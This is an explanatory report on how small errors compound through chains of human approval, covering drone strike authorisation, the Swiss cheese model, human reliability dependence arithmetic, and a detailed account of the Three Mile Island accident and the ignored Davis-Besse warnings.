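# Human-in-the-loop command: how small errors grow into large failures when many people are involved

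## What human-in-the-loop command is and how accidents in organisations are explained

Human-in-the-loop command is a way of running dangerous operations in which a weapon, a plant or software cannot take certain serious steps until a person approves them. In armed forces that person usually sits well up the chain of command, the ordered levels through which orders pass down and reports pass up, so several people handle the information before anyone acts on it. Control rooms, hospitals and trading firms have similar arrangements. Involving more people often gives more chances to notice a mistake, but inquiries into large accidents keep finding mistakes that passed through many people and sometimes grew along the way. Researchers have argued about why for nearly fifty years.

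### A chain of four people

In a made-up example, a sensor operator watching a drone's camera feed reports three trucks leaving a farm. An analyst identifies them as a convoy that intelligence staff have been looking for since the morning. An officer combines the report with the identification and recommends a strike, and a commander approves it.

An error can enter at any of these points. The operator can misjudge what is lying on a truck bed, or get one digit of a grid reference wrong. The analyst can match an accurate description to the wrong convoy. The officer has to fit the case into a few lines and may turn "probably" into a flat statement. The commander, with two recommendations waiting, can approve the wrong one.

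Each handover is also a chance to catch an error. The analyst can replay the feed, the officer can call a patrol that drove past the farm an hour ago, and the commander can ask what the recommendation is based on. Whether these checks work depends largely on whether the person checking has evidence beyond the previous person's account. A commander who sees only the recommendation can judge whether it is consistent, but it can be just as consistent with a wrong grid reference as with a right one. Doubt also diminishes as the report moves up the chain. The operator knew how blurred the picture was, but by the time the commander decides, nobody in the conversation may have seen it, and a small uncertainty about a truck bed can lead to a strike on the wrong people.

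### In the loop and on the loop

The commander in the example is a human in the loop, because the strike cannot happen without approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If that person does nothing, the strike goes ahead, so they have to notice any problem, decide what to do and intervene before the system strikes.

The Pentagon's terms differ from the academics'. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, says that human in the loop corresponds roughly to a "semi-autonomous" weapon, which can engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Human on the loop is closest to an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The match is loose, partly because one machine can fit both descriptions. The American defence company Anduril has marketed its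 Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on whether to engage. That operator is in the loop because of operating procedure as much as engineering, and a commander can change the procedure much faster than an engineer can rebuild the drone.

Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials often say it does. Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and there is no formal definition of "appropriate". Governments also have no shared definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*,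 a paper on that order from the think tank CSIS, argues that the software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. This matters for the four-person chain because a commander could approve every strike, and so be in the loop by any definition, while software did the work of both the operator and the analyst.

### Why organisations add people

The most obvious reason organisations split the work among several people is that no one person can watch a camera feed for hours, keep track of every unit in the district and know the rules of engagement by heart.

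People also check one another. Manno (2014), writing in *Safety* for a US Air Force safety office, treats each layer of an organisation as a chance to stop an error.

The law also requires somebody to answer for a strike. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, quotes allied forces' wording on this. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles state that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Responsibility can be hard to assign even when a named person approves the strike. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to look for cover. It is unclear whether the approval still covers a lone tank in the next field, or whether the commander would be responsible if the swarm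 then broke the laws of war.

These reasons produce different kinds of post, though all of them look like safeguards on an organisation chart. An analyst who is there to share the work does not repeat the operator's work, and so does not check it. A commander who is there to carry legal responsibility may not have the time or the evidence to do more than sign.

### Active errors and latent conditions

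The most widely used account of how safeguards fail comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, who came to the subject through a mistake he made one afternoon in the early 1970s. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of his work, recounts that he was making tea while his cat howled for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. Reason noticed that he had been doing two similar jobs side by side and had put the material of one into the container of the other, so the mistake was not random.

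Reason later distinguished active errors from latent conditions, and most accident investigators now use this distinction. An active error is a mistake made at the point of action that has an immediate effect, such as the operator's wrong digit. A latent condition is a weakness that an earlier decision left in the system, and it is harmless until something else goes wrong. In the four-person chain, it might be a reporting form with no space to record doubt, or a night roster that gives one analyst three feeds to watch.

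Reason (2000), in *Human error*, a short article for doctors, traces latent conditions to designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. Some of these conditions make mistakes more likely where the work is done, for example through fatigue or too few staff. Others leave a lasting gap in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts any more. Reason first called them latent "errors", but John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who worked with him, persuaded him to drop the word because a decision can leave a weakness without being a mistake. The three-feed roster, for example, may have been the best anyone could do with the staff available.

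The distinction matters after an accident because an inquiry that stops at the active error will usually end in blame or retraining. Reason acknowledged that blaming a person is emotionally satisfying and that it suits managers to keep the institution out of it, but he objected that the same circumstances tend to provoke the same errors in different people. He noted that in aviation maintenance, some 90% of quality lapses had turned out to be blameless. If the Air Force in the example replaces its analyst and keeps the roster, it should expect the next analyst to make the same error.

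### The Swiss cheese picture

In 1987 Reason and Wreathall sketched what became the Swiss cheese model on a paper napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes, based on the nuclear industry's practice of putting several defences one behind another, and Reason added holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, suggested the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s. The best-known version appeared in Reason's 2000 article.

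In the Swiss cheese model, layers of defence stand between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Some layers are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others are people or procedures. Each layer is like a slice of cheese with holes, except that these holes open, close and move. For example, an analyst who is alert at nine in the morning may not be at four the next morning. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice is solid at that spot. Harm comes when holes in many slices line up for a moment and leave a clear path through. Active errors tend to open holes briefly, while latent conditions can hold them open for years.

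An accident can happen without an active error, which users of the picture often miss. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, cites the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, in which the crews did nothing unsafe and management decisions before launch caused the losses.

Hopkins, a sociologist, was defending Reason against Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and one of Reason's sharpest critics. Leveson had called the Swiss cheese model a new version of a 1930s theory that compared accidents to a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins replies that in a row of dominoes, the first fall is sufficient to bring down the last. In Reason's account, each failure is necessary but not sufficient, so the accident would not have happened if any one barrier had held. Hopkins has the stronger argument, because Reason expected that the next barrier would usually hold.

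Leveson's other objection is harder to answer. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she says the model assumes that the barriers are independent. Hopkins reasons that if barriers are independent and each one seldom fails, they are very unlikely to all fail together. In a footnote, he grants that real barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he says this is not the fault of the model. He may be right, but someone who looks at the drawing sees separate slices and is reassured by how many there are.

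The four-person chain shows how several safeguards can fail together. Suppose the analyst, the officer and the commander behind the operator all work from the same form, with the same grid reference and no space to record doubt. One wrong digit then defeats all three safeguards. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because the safeguards depend on the same faulty thing. Adding a fifth person who reads the same form would provide very little extra protection.

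In 1988 Reason proposed that the higher a person stands in a hierarchy, the more latent conditions that person can create. So one decision about a form, made high enough up, can weaken every barrier below it in the same way. A fuller drawing in his 1997 book showed the organisation underneath the barriers as a source of their weaknesses, but the simpler drawing that became famous left the organisation out.

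Reason said that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model and that he had never meant it as a scientific model of that sort. People also misread the drawing, which limits its use as a shared language. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) showed it without labels to health professionals who were comfortable using it. Larouzee and Le Coze report that only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes, and that about half thought the arrow through the slices led to an error, when it leads to harm.

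### Three explanations for why the holes line up

The Swiss cheese model describes an accident after the fact, but it does little to explain why several defences would fail on the same day, and researchers disagree about the reason.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Perrow explains accidents by the structure of the system. He argues that when a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures will occasionally combine in ways that no designer or operator foresaw. He calls the resulting accident "normal" because it is a property of the system, even if it is rare.

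Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* summarises an example Perrow invented, which illustrates both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Somebody has a job interview, but their coffee pot cracks, and in the fuss they lock their car keys inside the flat. The neighbour's car has a dead generator. The buses are on strike, so every taxi is taken. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Here, a cracked coffee pot leads to the keys being locked in, and taxis seem to be a separate backup to the buses until the strike removes both. Tight coupling is the absence of slack, so that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. *When accidents are normal* quotes Perrow as saying there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". In the example, the slack is missing because the interview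 is at a fixed hour; with the whole day to get there, the same problems would only have been a nuisance.

A group of social scientists, mainly at Berkeley and the University of Michigan, studied high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous, complex work with far fewer serious accidents than expected. They attributed this to organisational habits such as rehearsing failures and letting the expert on the spot take over in an emergency.

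Leveson explains accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints, the limits a system must stay within to be safe. To analyse an accident, she asks who was supposed to enforce each limit and what stopped them.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) points out that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and therefore its results. An investigator looking for broken habits will find some in almost any workplace, so it is worth trying all three explanations on the same events.

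### How the cases were chosen

The cases that follow run from 1979 to 2026 and were chosen mainly because investigators documented them well enough to trace an error from one person to the next. They come from both industry and armed forces. Comparing them is fair because *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reports that accident investigations in different industries have found similar causes in very different settings.

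Accident inquiries are a skewed sample, though. Reason observed that the safety sciences know more about what causes accidents than about how people avoid them, because successes rarely attract attention. When the analyst replays the feed and sees that the trucks are carrying hay bales, nobody convenes an inquiry. Disasters alone would make every chain of command look useless, so this report also includes cases in which someone caught the error in time.

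## How small error rates combine across many steps and many people

In the made-up drone example, four people handled one strike. A real headquarters makes many such decisions, each with dozens of small steps, so an error rate that sounds harmless for one step can matter a great deal for the whole operation. Error rates given here without a source are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

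### Many steps in a row

Suppose that preparing a strike takes 50 steps, such as copying a grid reference or reading a time off a screen. Each step goes wrong 1% of the time, whatever happened at the other steps. The chance that all 50 go right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.61, which leaves a chance of about 39% that at least one goes wrong. For n independent steps with error rate p, the formula is:

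chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If staff get each step wrong 1% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 39% over 50 steps and 87% over 200. If they get each step wrong only 0.1% of the time, the chance over 50 steps falls to about 5%.

The formula holds only if the steps are independent. Suppose one clerk does all 50 steps, and on one day in a hundred is so tired that every step goes wrong, but makes no errors on other days. The average is still half an error per strike, but the chance of any error drops to 1%. A shared cause concentrates the errors on fewer days, so error-free days are more common but a bad day has many more errors.

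### Checkers who miss the same things

Organisations add checkers because multiplication can also reduce the error rate. If one checker misses a tenth of all errors and a second misses a tenth of those, only 1 error in 100 gets past both. A third checker would bring that down to 1 in 1,000. But the errors the first checker misses are often the ones that are hard to spot, and a second checker with the same training, reading the same page, will probably find them hard to spot too.

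One of the most widely used methods for estimating how small error rates combine comes from nuclear safety. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. They called full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

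THERP has five levels of dependence. The analyst starts with m, the rate at which the second checker would miss errors when working alone, and moves it a fraction d of the way towards 1. The second checker's miss rate for errors that the first checker has already missed is then m + d × (1 − m). Under high dependence, d is one half and the formula simplifies to (1 + m)/2, so a checker who normally misses 10% of errors misses 55% of those the first checker missed.

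| Level of dependence | Fraction d | Second checker's miss rate (10% when working alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% |
| Low | 1/20 | about 15% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | about 23% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

High dependence is like having a second checker who goes along with the first checker half the time and checks properly the other half.

An analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise a higher level when two actions happen close together in time or space, or when two people have similar status and training. They illustrate the levels with a tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again from the top, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first. Adding from the bottom the second time reduces the dependence to low, though a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. If the person waits a day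 and starts again, the arithmetic is practically independent, but they will probably repeat any misreading of an ambiguous instruction. If a customer gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, the firm's calculations depend completely on it, however good its accountants are.

The fractions also rest on judgement. Swain and Guttmann first tried steps of a quarter, a half and three quarters, but dropped them because the gap between zero and low dependence was far too large. They called the replacements interim values. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that analysts have used these values unchanged for over four decades and that they never had a documented technical basis. Most of the original chapter also concerns one person doing successive tasks, so applying the fractions to two people in a chain of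 command extends them beyond their main original use. They are still better than assuming independence, which Swain and Guttmann thought could grossly underestimate the effect of human error.

In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann are even less hopeful about supervisors. They estimate that an operator who receives a single spoken instruction, such as to reset a valve, will fail to carry it out about 1 time in 1,000. When that happens, they estimate a 90% chance that the supervisor will wrongly believe the job is done, because operators carry out such instructions so reliably that supervisors seldom check. The chance of an undetected failure is therefore 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009, which rounds to 0.001, so they advise analysts not to count the supervisor as a safeguard.

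### A thousand decisions

The table uses invented figures to show how much dependence affects the average number of wrong decisions that get through. In this example, a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. Two checkers look at each one, and either checker alone would miss 10% of the errors.

| How the checkers work | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 | 0.01 |
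| With high dependence | 0.55 | about 0.3 |
| All from the same wrong record | up to 10 | up to 10 |

Two independent checkers let through about one wrong decision in every ten batches of 1,000 decisions, while two highly dependent checkers let one through roughly every other batch. If each further checker depends on the previous one to the same degree, the headquarters needs five highly dependent checkers to do about as well as two independent ones.

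The bottom row shows common-cause failure, as with the shared form in the drone example, and adding a third checker doesn't reduce it. The figure is "up to" 10 because a checker may know something missing from the record, or some of the errors may not come from the record. If only two of the ten errors come from the record and the checkers are otherwise independent, about 2.08 wrong decisions get through. A third checker reduces that to about 2.01. Having someone check the record against a second source would help the headquarters more than adding a third checker.

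Swain and Guttmann give a smaller example of a common-cause failure. A technician sets up test equipment to calibrate three instruments, and gets the set-up wrong 1 time in 100. A faulty set-up makes all three instruments look as if they need adjusting. The technician adjusts the first without suspecting a problem. When the second also seems to need adjusting, the technician becomes suspicious 90% of the time and rechecks the equipment, and otherwise carries on and gets all three wrong. The chance of three wrong instruments is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. It would be 1 in a million if the three errors were independent and each had a 1% chance.

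They then split the faults by size. If the fault is large, they expect the technician to become suspicious 90% of the time at the first instrument and, if not then, 99% of the time at the second. Only 1 large fault in 1,000 survives, compared with 1 small fault in 10. These figures are the analysts' own judgements, but they suggest one way a small error could do more damage than a large one, since a small adjustment is less likely to seem odd.

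### One approval or several

Checkers have to let correct decisions through as well as catch wrong ones, and people who are quick to refuse will refuse some correct ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed this problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* for organisations that choose between good and bad projects. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at each level, with a "polyarchy", in which several people can each approve a project on their own.

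Suppose two people judge a proposal independently, and each approves it with probability p. If both must approve, the proposal passes with probability p². If either can approve it alone, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², because it fails only when both refuse. Suppose p is 10% for wrong proposals and 90% for correct ones.

| Who has to approve | Wrong proposals approved | Correct proposals approved |
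|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two people | 1% | 81% |
| Either of two people | 19% | 99% |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | 97.2% |

Requiring both people to approve cuts wrong approvals to a tenth, but it nearly doubles refusals of correct proposals, from 10% to 19%. With five required sign-offs, 41% of correct proposals would be refused. In the thousand decisions, of which 990 are correct, a second required sign-off blocks an average of 0.9 more wrong decisions and about 89 more correct ones. If the second person is highly dependent on the first, both numbers halve.

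Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a refusal does. Delaying a planned strike on a building by a day may do little harm, so requiring both signatures makes sense. Wrongly refusing to shut down an overheating plant could cause a disaster, so it is safer to let anyone shut it down. A human in the loop is an approval in series, which protects only against actions that should not happen and can make a failure to act more likely.

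On the figures in the table's bottom row, requiring two out of three people to agree beats relying on a single person on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their analysis to committees of this kind, including how large they should be and how many members should have to agree when each evaluation has a cost. The committee's advantage depends on all three people studying every proposal properly. If two of them wait to hear what the third thinks, the committee's decisions will be closer to those of a single person.

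### What gets lost between levels

A decision can also degrade on its way through an organisation without anyone making a clear mistake. The economist Oliver Williamson used this to explain why firms cannot grow for ever in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). In his model, each level carries out only a fraction of what the level above intended. If that fraction is 90%, about 73% of the original intention remains after three levels and about 59% (0.9^5) after five. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* describes simulations with 3 to 11 levels, some of which test what happens when control deteriorates further at each level.

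Williamson's model is static. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) let the quality of communication between levels change over time. They used a simulation to argue that irreversible loss of control is plausible in every hierarchy. This is a conjecture, and the simulation can show only that it follows from their assumptions.

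A constant 10% loss per level is also too simple for the drone example. The grid reference either arrives intact or it doesn't, and it can pass through ten levels unchanged if everyone forwards the same file. The operator's doubt, however, can disappear at the first summary.

Removing levels is hard because they keep the number of conversations manageable. A group of n people needs n(n − 1)/2 links for everyone to be able to talk directly to everyone else. Four people need 6 links, ten need 45 and fifty need 1,225. If the fifty are in a chain of command where each person reports to one superior, they need only 49 links, but 1,176 pairs have no direct link. The patrol that drove past the farm and the analyst who misidentified the trucks could easily be one of those pairs, and unless someone above them thinks to ask, nobody compares what the patrol saw with what the analyst concluded.

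### What the sums leave out

People often catch their own mistakes, or a colleague catches them in time. If they correct half of all errors before harm results, the effective error rate in the 50-step example falls from 1% to 0.5% per step, and the chance of at least one uncorrected error falls from 39% to 22%. Swain and Guttmann include such recovery in their method, but say it often depends too much on the situation for them to give a general estimate.

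An error can also change the situation for the next person. It might set off an alarm that makes everyone more careful, or cause so much anxiety that the next task goes wrong too. Swain and Guttmann describe both effects but model only the second kind, in which one failure makes another more likely, because they considered the opposite rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a power plant. Modeling only this kind is still the usual practice, according to *Human Failure Event Dependence*, a conference paper on the limits of the approach.

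An early mistake can make later ones much more likely. If an operator has 20 steps left, each with a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one further error is about 18%. If an early mistake leaves the operator with confusing readings that raise the error rate to 10% per step, the chance is about 88%. A formula with one fixed error rate would miss this increase. In May 2021, the NRC published a newer dependency model, in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. This seems a better description of how accidents develop, though the analyst has to foresee those circumstances.

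### How well the predictions match real crews

Human reliability analysis (HRA) methods, such as THERP, estimate how often people will fail at a task. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Tran and colleagues, 2008) reviews the literature on how to test them. One of the largest tests was the International HRA Empirical Study, summarised in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (2018), a conference presentation on the work of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how reactor crews would cope with simulated accidents, such as a ruptured steam generator tube or a loss of feedwater. Fourteen crews then worked through the accidents in Halden's simulator. The analysts also predicted which conditions would make each task difficult, so that assessors could compare the reasons for difficulty as well as the failure rates. *Assessment of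 HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers both this study and a later American one, including comparisons of predictions made with the same method.

Fourteen crews is a large sample for a simulator study but a very small one for measuring a rare error. If a task really fails 1 time in 100, all fourteen crews will succeed about 87% of the time. If it fails 1 time in 1,000, they will all succeed about 99% of the time. Seeing no failures therefore does little to show which rate is correct, although one is ten times the other. Tests of this size can show whether analysts identified the hard tasks and understood why they were hard. But a long chain of checks looks safe because multiplying several error rates together gives a very small probability, and these tests cannot confirm probabilities that small.

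Yang and Park tested THERP's dependence values more directly, though on a small scale, using data from student operators who raised a simulated reactor's power from 2% to 50%. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. For pairs of actions, they counted how often the second failed after the first had failed, and calculated the fraction d from that. In the eight pairs they list, d ranged from about 20% to 100%. Three pairs were close to the 50% that THERP assigns to high dependence, and all eight were above its value for moderate dependence.

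These results suggest that the standard values may be too optimistic, but each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed. Every listed pair had at least one such run, which also pushes the estimates up. In a preliminary analysis, Yang and Park found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different parts of the display. Having the instructions on the same page of the procedure made no clear difference.

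## Three Mile Island, 1979: small faults that nobody could see together

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Middletown, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the core of its second reactor partly melted after several faults that would each have been minor alone. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, it was the most serious accident in the operating history of American commercial nuclear power, though it released little radiation. The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, around a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

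The reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours while trained operators stood at their instruments. They could have stopped the leak at any time by closing one valve. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the Kemeny Commission appointed by President Carter, explains why they didn't. The times below follow its account.

### The first eight minutes

In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. There it heats a separate supply of water, called feedwater, which boils and drives the turbine. The feedwater pumps stopped at 36 seconds after 4 a.m. Workers had been trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. Perrow traces the shutdown to perhaps a cupful of water that leaked past a seal into an air line. The NRC leaves open whether the fault was mechanical or electrical.

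The turbine shut down, and the pressure rose in the reactor's own water. Three seconds after the pumps stopped, a relief valve opened to let some of it out. Five seconds later the reactor shut down automatically. All of this was normal. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 6% of its full power, so it still needs cooling.

The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether power was reaching the mechanism that opened the valve, not the valve's actual position. The plant's owner had added the light as a safeguard after an incident with the same valve a year earlier, and it helped to hide this failure.

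Meanwhile, backup pumps had started to replace the lost feedwater. An operator saw they were running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Staff had closed both valves two days before to test the pumps, and had probably forgotten to reopen them. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag hung over one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. Eight minutes into the accident, an operator noticed and opened the valves. The Commission thought this delay had little effect on the core, but it did distract a crew that was already fully occupied.

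### Why the crew cut off the water

About two minutes in, the falling pressure started the emergency injection pumps, which forced roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. The crew saw the water level climbing in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's pipework. It normally holds water with steam above it, and the steam keeps the pressure steady. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, which operators call "going solid", because without the steam a small change in the volume of water can cause a pressure surge that damages the pipes. So about two and a half minutes after the injection started, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

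The level was rising because of the leak. The stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer, and as steam escaped through it, water moved up into the tank from below. As the pressure fell, water near the core began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the tank. The level in the tank could therefore rise even though the system as a whole held no more water than before.

No instrument measured the water level over the core. The NRC explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so the designers saw no need for one. The crew saw a high water level in the pressurizer and inferred that the core was covered. This was the kind of common-cause failure that extra checkers don't catch, because everyone in the room relied on the same gauge and had learned the same rule for reading it.

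They had evidence against this reading. The pressure kept falling, which made little sense if the system was too full, while the temperature of the reactor's water stayed constant. The Commission thought this combination should have alerted them to a leak. The operators also saw readings as high as 285°F from the pipe that drained the relief valve, and the plant's procedures treated anything above 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But one of the valves feeding the pipe had been leaking slightly for some time, so they were used to temperatures around 200°F and attributed the extra heat to the relief valve's first, normal opening. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the trivial. The computer that printed them fell hours behind.

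### The next sixteen hours

Shortly after 5 a.m., the four pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The crew turned off two of them at 5:14 to prevent damage and the other two at 5:41. The steam and water then separated, and the water level soon fell below the top of the core.

At 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened, the crew stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve behind it. Most accounts credit Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. The manufacturer's representative also asked about the block valve on a conference call around that time. Neither man had spent the night explaining away the readings, which may be why they thought of the block valve. Under the nuclear industry's dependence levels, a newcomer checks more independently than a colleague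 who has already agreed with the diagnosis.

After the valve was closed, the crew still held back the emergency injection and the core went on overheating. The station manager declared a general emergency at 7:24. Later that morning technicians measured temperatures inside the core directly and got some readings above 2,000°F and others of only about 200°F. Their supervisor doubted all the readings because some looked impossibly low, and the station manager discounted them. Just before 2 p.m. hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the reactor building. People in the control room heard a thud and thought it came from a ventilation damper. The crew got water circulating steadily through the core again at about 7:50 that evening.

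Later examinations showed that at least 45% of the core had melted. Almost 19 tonnes of the material ended up at the bottom of the reactor vessel.

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps running, but it also criticised the training, the procedures, the control room and the NRC. The manufacturer's training simulator, for instance, could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level with falling pressure, so no crew could have practised on it for that combination.

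### The same sequence eighteen months earlier

Another crew had already faced that combination in a real plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977, the plant's relief valve received nine signals to open or close within 40 seconds and stuck open after one of them, according to a timed account in NRC files. An operator shut down the reactor by hand, and 70 seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough to start the emergency injection. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut the injection.

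They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed the block valve, and the core was unharmed. They were also lucky that the reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, compared with 97% at Three Mile Island.

An NRC summary listed the event under "Valve malfunctions" and recorded that the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. The heading was accurate, but it drew attention to the hardware. Relief valves were known to stick and had done so several times at Babcock & Wilcox plants. A competent crew had also turned off the emergency cooling during a leak, which was more useful for other plants to know.

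Some engineers at Babcock & Wilcox saw this. Joseph Kelly, who had investigated the event, wrote to colleagues in November 1977 suggesting clearer instructions for operators. One of them replied that the Davis-Besse crew had acted correctly, given their training. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned in a stronger memo that the same actions at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed a rule for when operators could safely reduce the injection.

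Dunn's warning went to the part of the company that dealt with customers, where staff worried that keeping the pumps on might make the system go solid. In August 1978 a manager there asked another department to settle the question. Nobody rejected the warning, but the question was still open when the Three Mile Island accident happened nearly eight months later, and no utility had received the new instruction.

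Both crews cut the water because Babcock & Wilcox had taught operators to fear a solid system. When one of the company's engineers pointed out the danger in this, his reviewers had the same fear, and it held up his memo. Their concern was reasonable, since going solid can damage a plant, but somebody had to decide which danger was worse, and the company's procedure let each department wait for another to do so.

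Warnings from outside were no more effective. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out that pressurizer level could mislead operators during a small leak, and his analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had been pressing his concerns about Davis-Besse, met with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident.

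After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The NRC's list of changes that followed the accident includes programmes for quickly sharing operating experience.

### Perrow's argument

Perrow wrote a paper on the accident for the Kemeny Commission's staff and later developed it into *Normal Accidents*. He thought the Commission had been too hard on the operators. The failures that started the accident all happened within about 13 seconds, and in his view nobody could have been expected to understand how they combined. The correct response was obvious only to people who already knew the valve was open.

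Perrow called this a system accident, his other term for a normal accident. He distinguished it from a component failure accident, in which something breaks and the damage, even if severe, follows a foreseeable path, as when a dam collapses and floods the valley below. He thought system accidents were rarer.

His argument about organisations starts from what each property of a system requires of the people running it. In an interactively complex system, nobody can write instructions for every combination of faults, so the people closest to the trouble need discretion to investigate, try things and change their minds. A tightly coupled system leaves no time for this. Everyone has to respond immediately and in the same way, so someone in authority must decide the response beforehand and insist on it.

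A system with both properties needs both kinds of control. Headquarters will sometimes prescribe the wrong response to a situation it did not foresee, but if operators are free to improvise, the effects of a wrong guess can spread through the plant before anyone can correct it. Perrow concluded that no organisation could fully provide both kinds of control, and that redesigning the chain of command would not remove the problem. He classified systems as follows, using "linear" for those whose parts mostly affect one another in expected and visible ways.

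| | Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | Dams, power grids, railways: central control works | Assembly lines, post offices: either kind works |
| **Interactively complex** | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions: the demands conflict | Universities, research firms, mines: local discretion works |

Perrow's argument led him to the unpopular conclusion that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because he thought their accidents were both inevitable and potentially catastrophic. He was willing to tolerate and improve chemical plants and aircraft.

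### How well it fits the accident

Interactive complexity explains a lot about Three Mile Island. A leak made a tank look full, and a failed pump in one system distracted people from a failed valve in another. It's much less clear that tight coupling did the damage. The core was still covered when the crew turned off the last circulation pumps, 100 minutes into the accident, and until then they could probably have saved it by turning the injection back on. The Davis-Besse crew needed about 20 minutes to find the same fault. Perrow could rightly answer that a hot core can't be paused while people think, but the crew at Three Mile Island lacked reliable information and had more time than his theory would suggest.

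The dilemma about control was also less sharp than he made it. After the accident, the NRC told plants to leave emergency injection on until specified measurements showed it was safe to reduce it. This central rule left crews free to investigate while the pumps ran. Plants later adopted emergency procedures that start from symptoms, such as low pressure, so that operators can protect the core before they know what has gone wrong. Each shift also got a technical adviser to take a broader view of the plant. These measures reduce how often a crew has to get the diagnosis right the first time, though they do not remove the conflict between rules and discretion.

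Hopkins, who defended Reason against Leveson, criticizes Perrow. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argues that ordinary management failures explain the accident, above all the failure to pass on what people had learned from Davis-Besse. This objection is serious because Three Mile Island is the model case for Perrow's theory. He had already argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that the theory applied to very few accidents and that its main terms were poorly defined.

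Perrow accepted much of the point about other disasters. He attributed the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of Challenger to more ordinary failures, including pressure to keep production going, and did not count them as system accidents. He said his theory differed from others in claiming that some systems would have accidents even if everyone involved tried very hard to run them safely. He also thought warnings look much clearer afterwards than when they arrive among hundreds of other memos.

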